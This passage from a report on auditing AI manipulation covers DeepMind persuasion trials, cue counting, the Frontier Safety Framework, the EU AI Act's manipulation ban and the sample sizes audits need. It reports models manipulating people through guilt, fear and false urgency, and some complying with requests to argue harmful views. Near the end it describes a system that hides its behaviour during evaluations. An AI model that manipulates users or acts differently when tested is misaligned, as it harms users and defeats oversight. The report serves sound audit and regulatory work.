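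To test whether susceptibility differs between countries, a researcher would subtract the result for the cards from the result for the assistant in each country and compare the differences. The sample may be too small for this comparison. With roughly 400 people per condition in each country, the margin of error for comparing the effect on petitions between Britain and the United States is about 9 percentage points, larger than the effect itself (5 to 7 points). Testing a model where people will use it is sensible, but more as a precaution than because of these results.

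### Why counting cues does not predict belief change

*Cue frequency*, which Google DeepMind calls propensity, is the share of the assistant's messages that contain at least one of eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, raising doubt about the user's environment, raising doubt about her perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. A language model checked every message in the policy conversations for these cues and found them in 30.3% of the cue-instructed assistant's messages and 8.8% of the goal-only assistant's.

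The cue-instructed assistant used cues in more than three times as many messages as the goal-only assistant, but outcomes hardly changed. The share of people whose belief strengthened was 1 percentage point higher (−4 to 6), and the share who flipped was about 3 points higher (−3 to 9). With the goal-only assistant, these shares were already 8 and 14 points higher than with the cards. Cues may therefore add something, but most of the advantage over the cards came without the instruction to use them.

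This evidence comes from two versions of one model in one domain. Akbulut and colleagues did not count cues in finance or health, where the two assistants' effects differed. So "does not consistently predict" fairly describes the finding, but "is unrelated" would overstate it. A stronger test would randomly assign people to a dozen assistants with different cue frequencies and see whether belief change rises with frequency.

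Measurement error also makes the relation harder to see. The model that counted cues agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with ordinary people on only 57% of a set of difficult messages. Experts and ordinary people also agreed with each other no better than chance. Such errors matter most when cues are rare. If the model wrongly flagged 4% of messages without cues, more than 40% of the cues it counted for the goal-only assistant would be false alarms.

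Transcripts alone can therefore show that a model attempts manipulation, but a low count of manipulative cues does not show that the model has little influence. The eight cues also exclude most false statements and any one-sided selection of true ones, and the political trials suggest that models persuade people by making many factual claims. An auditor who counted only cues could pass a model that misleads users calmly and in great detail. Belief ratings cannot be used to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, so an auditor needs both cue counts and belief ratings.

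### Why guilt can look ineffective

Akbulut and colleagues also correlated individual cues with outcomes. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs and behaviour, while those that maligned an out-group or sowed doubt about the user's environment were more likely to change beliefs. They describe these correlations as exploratory and did not correct them for multiple tests.

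Nobody randomised which cues a person met, so the correlations have the same problem as a mediation analysis. An assistant may turn to guilt precisely when someone resists. In a fictitious example, appeals to guilt raise everyone's chance of flipping by 10 percentage points, but the assistant uses them mostly on resistant people:

| Participants | Guilt used | Flipped | Guilt not used | Flipped |
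|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 resistant | 60 | 18 (30%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| 100 open-minded | 20 | 14 (70%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Everyone | 80 | 32 (40%) | 120 | 56 (47%) |

Appeals to guilt appear to lower the chance of a flip by 7 percentage points. A developer who believed this might decide that such appeals are harmless and stop looking for them. Randomising the next message, as Fresh and Shin propose, would show their actual effect.

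### From odds ratios to a threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in the third version, published that September. In the current version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, making it reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the level exploratory.

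Each critical level has a lower *alert threshold* as an early warning. When a model reaches it, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response, which usually includes safeguards such as monitoring. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the response may include changing the alert threshold.

The manipulation results in the Gemini 3 model card, a public summary of the model's properties and tests, came from an earlier, smaller round of this evaluation. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it involved 610 people in Britain. Of these, 189 read cards and 421 talked to a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most outcomes. It used manipulative cues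 more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not do significantly better. The company concluded that the model had not come near the alert threshold or reached the critical level. The March 2026 paper extended the published evidence to finance, health and two more countries.

The comparison between the two models was not very precise. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, only about half of them would have started on the opposite side, so the margin of error for the difference in flip rates would be nearly 10 percentage points. A new model could be noticeably more persuasive than the old one without the test detecting it.

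Outsiders also cannot check the conclusion, because the report gives no number for the alert threshold. An odds ratio of 2 might be close to it or far below. Estimating severe harm from an odds ratio would require knowing how many people a manipulator could reach, how long the effect lasts and what people would do as a result. The evaluation measured beliefs minutes after a conversation, and people risked a few pounds at most. Researchers could not ethically talk participants into ruinous investments, but they could have run a follow-up survey to see whether the effect lasted.

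How readily a model agrees to manipulate people also affects the risk of misuse, and the evidence on Gemini 3 Pro conflicts. Google DeepMind reports that outside testers sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that it complied with almost any request to persuade someone of a harmful view, while the latest GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. The two groups probably asked for different things, so both results could be right. But a company that relies on refusals as a safeguard should give more weight to the test in which the model failed.

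### OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparable threshold for manipulation in its main safety policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability, but persuasion is not one of them. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI instead addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet European requirements, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It sets risk tiers for cyberattacks but not for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. Monitoring can uncover an influence campaign that no laboratory test would predict, but it usually lacks a control group, so it cannot show how much the campaign changed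 people's beliefs. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic assesses harmful manipulation under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it maintains to meet legal requirements.

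## What European rules require an audit of manipulation to show

The European requirements behind OpenAI's framework come from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 of the Act bans some manipulative systems. Whether a company has broken this ban depends largely on what its system caused, so an auditor needs many of the methods that researchers use in persuasion trials. Developers of the most advanced models also have a duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including manipulation, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can meet it.

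### The ban and the code

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* reproduce and interpret the Act's ban on manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distortion must lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or to others. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same harm condition but does not require an impaired ability to decide.

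Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left both bans unchanged. It added new bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

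The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any action under Article 5 by early 2026, so there was no precedent for how a regulator would weigh evidence from a persuasion trial.

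Developers who follow the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They estimate how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable and, if not, reduce it and assess it again. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world. The code has limited legal force, and the 2026 amendment states that following such a code creates no presumption that a company complies with the AI Act.

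The ban applies to AI systems, while this chapter of the code covers the models inside them. A model's response policy depends on its instructions and settings, so the same model could power a tutoring assistant that complies with the ban and a sales assistant that violates it. A developer's test under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that another company builds with different instructions.

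### From legal conditions to estimands

The European Commission requires a plausible causal link running from the technique through the distorted behaviour to the harm. Suppose a bank's assistant tells customers that a loan offer ends tonight, which is false, and some of them take out expensive loans they cannot repay. An auditor would have to examine three claims:

| Claim | Quantity to estimate | Design | Access needed |
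|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant used a listed technique | Share of conversations with a false deadline | Sample the logs; replay conversations with and without the suspected instruction | Logs, system instructions, the model version used at the time |
| The technique distorted behaviour | Difference in borrowing, and in understanding of the loan, with and without false deadlines | Randomised trial | Both versions of the assistant, and the ability to assign people at random |
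| Significant harm followed or was likely | Difference in the number of people in serious debt | Past randomised releases, long follow-up or, before release, milder substitutes | Records of who had which version and what happened to them |

The first claim does not require anyone at the bank to have intended the deception. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data. But it says a system that only incidentally states falsehoods may fall outside the ban, especially if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. An auditor could check whether the errors tend to push users in one direction. If the assistant invents deadlines but never invents reasons to wait, its errors are unlikely to be random, although this pattern alone does not show what caused them.

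The second claim concerns potential outcomes, since it compares what customers decided with what they would otherwise have decided. The natural comparison is with the same assistant without the false deadlines. A comparison with no assistant would mix the effect of the deadlines with the effect of everything else the assistant told customers, including useful information.

Lawful persuasion also changes decisions, so more borrowing alone would not show that the assistant impaired anyone's ability to decide. The European Commission says an informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the system might be affecting the person. An auditor can measure this knowledge by asking participants what the loan costs, whether the offer really ends tonight and whether the assistant was trying to sell them something. If false deadlines increase borrowing and lower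 scores on these questions, the result looks like distortion, whereas a rise in both looks more like persuasion. The scores are more informative than the borrowing figures alone, but they do not prove that misunderstanding caused the extra loans, for the same reason that a mediation analysis would not.

An audit also needs to check more than the accuracy of the assistant's statements. The Commission draws on European consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. This matches the finding that an assistant instructed to be accurate could still strengthen belief in conspiracy theories.

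### Linking the decision to the harm

Suppose the bank had tried out the deadline message before adopting it, on 10,000 randomly chosen customers, while another 10,000 had the same assistant without it. Its records would then already contain the experiment that the auditor needs:

| Outcome | With false deadline | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Took the loan | 300 | 100 |
| In serious debt a year later | 50 | 20 |

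The message produced about 200 extra loans and 30 extra cases of serious debt. If it caused debt only by causing people to borrow, and deterred nobody from borrowing, about 15% of the extra borrowers (30 out of 200) fell into serious debt because of their loans. This is a complier average effect, with assignment as the instrument. Comparing borrowers with other customers would mislead, because people who take expensive loans are often short of money already.

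The same figures help with individual cases. The Commission's main test is whether a technique would impair an average member of the group it affects, but the Commission also allows authorities to look at specific people, for example when an assistant tailors its manipulation to each user. A trial can't show what one customer would have done without the false deadline, but it can show how likely it is that a borrower took the loan because of it. Only about 100 of the customers who saw the deadline would have borrowed without it, so at least 200 of the 300 borrowers took the loan because of it. For a borrower picked at random, that probability is therefore at least two thirds, apart from sampling error. It may be higher or lower for a borrower about whom the auditor knows more.

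The legal standard requires less evidence than this. Under the guidelines, a system need only be likely to distort behaviour or capable of doing so, and the consumer-law test they draw on is explicitly not statistical. A regulator could therefore act without experimental evidence, and a statistically insignificant result would not clear a company. An auditor with such a result should check how much harm the confidence interval does not rule out. However, the European Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines.

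A company's liability also depends on whether it could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable precautions. Because the standard is objective, a company probably could not protect itself by avoiding tests that its competitors routinely run.

### Before and after release

Before release, a developer can randomly assign volunteers to different versions of an assistant and measure how effectively it manipulates them, but has to guess how often users will see manipulative messages. After release, the company's logs can show which users saw them, how often and in which version. But logs usually lack a fair control group. For example, users who saw a false loan deadline were probably already asking about loans, so they aren't comparable to users who didn't see one.

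A company can fill this gap by keeping a small random group of users on a version without the suspected feature. Comparing them with other users gives the assignment effect under ordinary use, at users' actual level of exposure. An outside auditor who cannot do this has to multiply the efficacy measured in a trial by the exposure recorded in the logs, and assume that the technique works as well on users at home as on paid volunteers.

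The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive responsibility for supervising most assistants whose developer also made the underlying model. Under the amended text, the office can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, require them to keep data and documents, and appoint independent auditors. The power to make companies keep data matters because auditors can't reconstruct what users saw in past conversations if the logs have been deleted. To replay those conversations, auditors also need the old model in working order, and it is unclear whether "data and documents" covers the model.

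The new powers do not expressly include ordering a company to randomise its users, but independent auditors with access to the assistant could run their own trial on volunteers. A company under investigation can also offer commitments that the AI Office then makes binding, and these could include a randomised comparison. Data protection law still applies to the logs, which may contain highly private information.

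### How many people a trial needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a trial needs about this many people in each of two equal groups:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The overt conversation about universal basic income had an effect of 0.36 SD, which a trial could detect with about 120 people per group. Detecting the covert assistant's effect of 0.034 SD would take about 13,600 per group.

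Asking participants for a rating before the treatment reduces this number. If that rating has a correlation of r with the final one, the auditor can multiply n by 1 − r². With r = 0.85, this factor is 0.28, so about 3,800 people per group need to complete the final survey. If 81% do, as in the covert trial, the auditor must start with about 4,700 per group.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* had 2,566 people in its main comparison and a standard error of 0.018 SD. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, the trial had only about a 60% chance of detecting it with its one-sided test. An auditor who repeated the trial at the same size and found no significant effect would learn little about whether the effect exists, but could still rule out a large one.

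A trial needs many more people when few of them are exposed to the technique. Basic income came up in conversation for 60% of the covert group. If it had come up for only 12%, and the remarks had worked equally well on those people, the average effect would have been a fifth as large and the trial would have needed 25 times as many people, or about 95,000 per group. Recruiting people whose earlier conversations suggest they will be exposed to the technique reduces the number needed, but the result then applies only to people like them.

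Serious harm may be rarer still. Detecting a rise from 1 case in 10,000 people to 2 would take about 235,000 people per group, and a baseline rating would probably help little with such a rare event. A company with millions of users could run a trial that large, but few laboratories could.

An auditor should design the audit to detect the smallest effect that would matter, rather than copy the result of an earlier trial. The Act does not set 0.034 SD as a threshold. For false deadlines on loans, the smallest important effect might be one extra ruined customer in 10,000, while for a political assistant it might be a shift large enough to change a close vote.

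### Exposure multiplied by effect

Multiplying exposure by effect, as in the comparison of chatbots with leaflets, shows how a common influence compares with a rare one. The first row counts everyone in the covert group to whom the assistant mentioned basic income, whether or not it argued its side:

| Influence | Share of users reached | Effect on those reached | Average effect on all users |
|---|---|---|---|
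| Covert remarks, as in the trial | 60% | 0.057 SD | 0.034 SD |
| Overt conversation, fairly common | 9.4% | 0.36 SD | 0.034 SD |
| Overt conversation, rare | 1% | 0.36 SD | 0.0036 SD |

Overt conversations would have to reach only about one user in eleven to match the overall effect of the covert remarks. This estimate probably makes overt persuasion look more effective than it is, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. The calculation also assumes that the people reached in ordinary use respond like those in the trial.

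An assistant that slightly nudges half the population may be a serious risk under the code, which covers harm to society as a whole, including to democratic processes. It fits Article 5 less well because the European Commission says the effect on individuals must always be material, even though it also counts the number of people affected when judging how significant a harm is.

An average can hide the cases that Article 5 is meant to prevent. Suppose two financial assistants have a million users each. The first costs every user €2, and the second costs 100 users €20,000 each and the rest nothing. Both cause an average loss of €2, but only the second has seriously harmed anyone. If the second also saved every other user €2, its average effect would be about zero, even though the same 100 people would still have lost €20,000 each.

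The auditor should therefore decide in advance what counts as serious harm and compare how many people in each condition suffer it. The guidelines list severity, duration, reversibility and the victims' vulnerability as relevant factors. The sample also needs enough vulnerable people. If 5% of participants belong to a vulnerable group, a trial with 3,800 people per condition includes only 190 of them in each. The smallest effect it could reliably detect among them is about 0.15 SD, more than four times the smallest it could detect overall, so the auditor may have to recruit extra people from that group.

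The Commission also notes that psychological harm can build up gradually, so the auditor needs follow-up surveys like those in the conspiracy trials, with the same attention to who drops out.

### Harm that auditors may not cause

The most direct test of the third claim would be to assign people to a manipulative assistant and count how many it seriously harms. No ethics committee should approve such an experiment, and it might also be illegal. The Act's special rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, as amended, do not override Article 5.

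Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured outcomes well short of significant harm, such as whether participants invested a £1 bonus. They argue that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. That is a good reason to measure small effects, but it does not show that an assistant that can influence how people invest £1 could also influence how they invest their life savings. The effect could be smaller because people may think harder when more is at stake, or larger because the assistant may have weeks instead of minutes to influence them.

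An auditor can test part of this assumption by randomising the stake. If an assistant raises the share of participants who invest by 10 percentage points at a £1 stake, 6 points at £5 and 2 points at £20, the auditor has reason to doubt that it would have much effect on larger sums. If the effect stays at 10 points, she has more reason for concern, although she is still extrapolating from £20 to thousands.

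For an assistant already in use, an auditor can test a suspected technique by having the company remove it for a random half of users, rather than exposing users to it. The other half keep the product they already had, so nobody is worse off than before the trial. But if the evidence of harm is already strong, leaving anyone with the old version is hard to defend. The company could then remove the technique for everyone over a few days, in random order, which would allow a short comparison without delaying the fix for long. This would reveal quick effects, such as new loans, but not slow ones, such as dependence on a companion.

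The limit on experiments is strictest for the groups that Article 5(1)(b) protects. The European Commission describes an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous challenges. A researcher could ask children which of two harmless games they would rather play after talking to the toy, but she could not let the toy encourage them to attempt a dangerous climb. For such products, an auditor has to rely more on the system's output.

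### The case for auditing outputs alone

Auditing only outputs is cheap, puts nobody at risk and is easy to repeat whenever the model changes. Akbulut and colleagues add that developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release, and that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. Outputs and instructions can also be strong evidence of a system's aim. If the bank's instructions tell the assistant to invent deadlines, an auditor can see their purpose without running a trial.

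Even infrequent techniques are not hard to capture if the auditor has realistic conversations. In the covert trial, the assistant mentioned universal basic income in 3.4% of conversations, so a random sample of 87 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one mention. For a technique that appears once in 10,000 conversations, the same chance would require a sample of about 30,000. Recognising the technique is harder than capturing it, because one sentence about basic income looks innocent to someone who does not know that the assistant is promoting a view. Replaying the same conversations with and without the hidden instruction would make the pattern much clearer.

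This approach examines outputs, which provide direct evidence only for the first claim. Whether a message distorts a decision depends on the person reading it, and simulated users are informative only to the extent that they resemble real ones. In Google DeepMind's test, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people's beliefs changed.

An assistant may also behave differently when it is being tested. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to recognise an evaluation and suspends its undesired behaviour until the evaluation is over. An auditor who writes her own test questions could miss this. She would be more likely to detect it if she compared the assistant's original messages to users with its replies when she replayed the same conversations. This again requires access to the logs.
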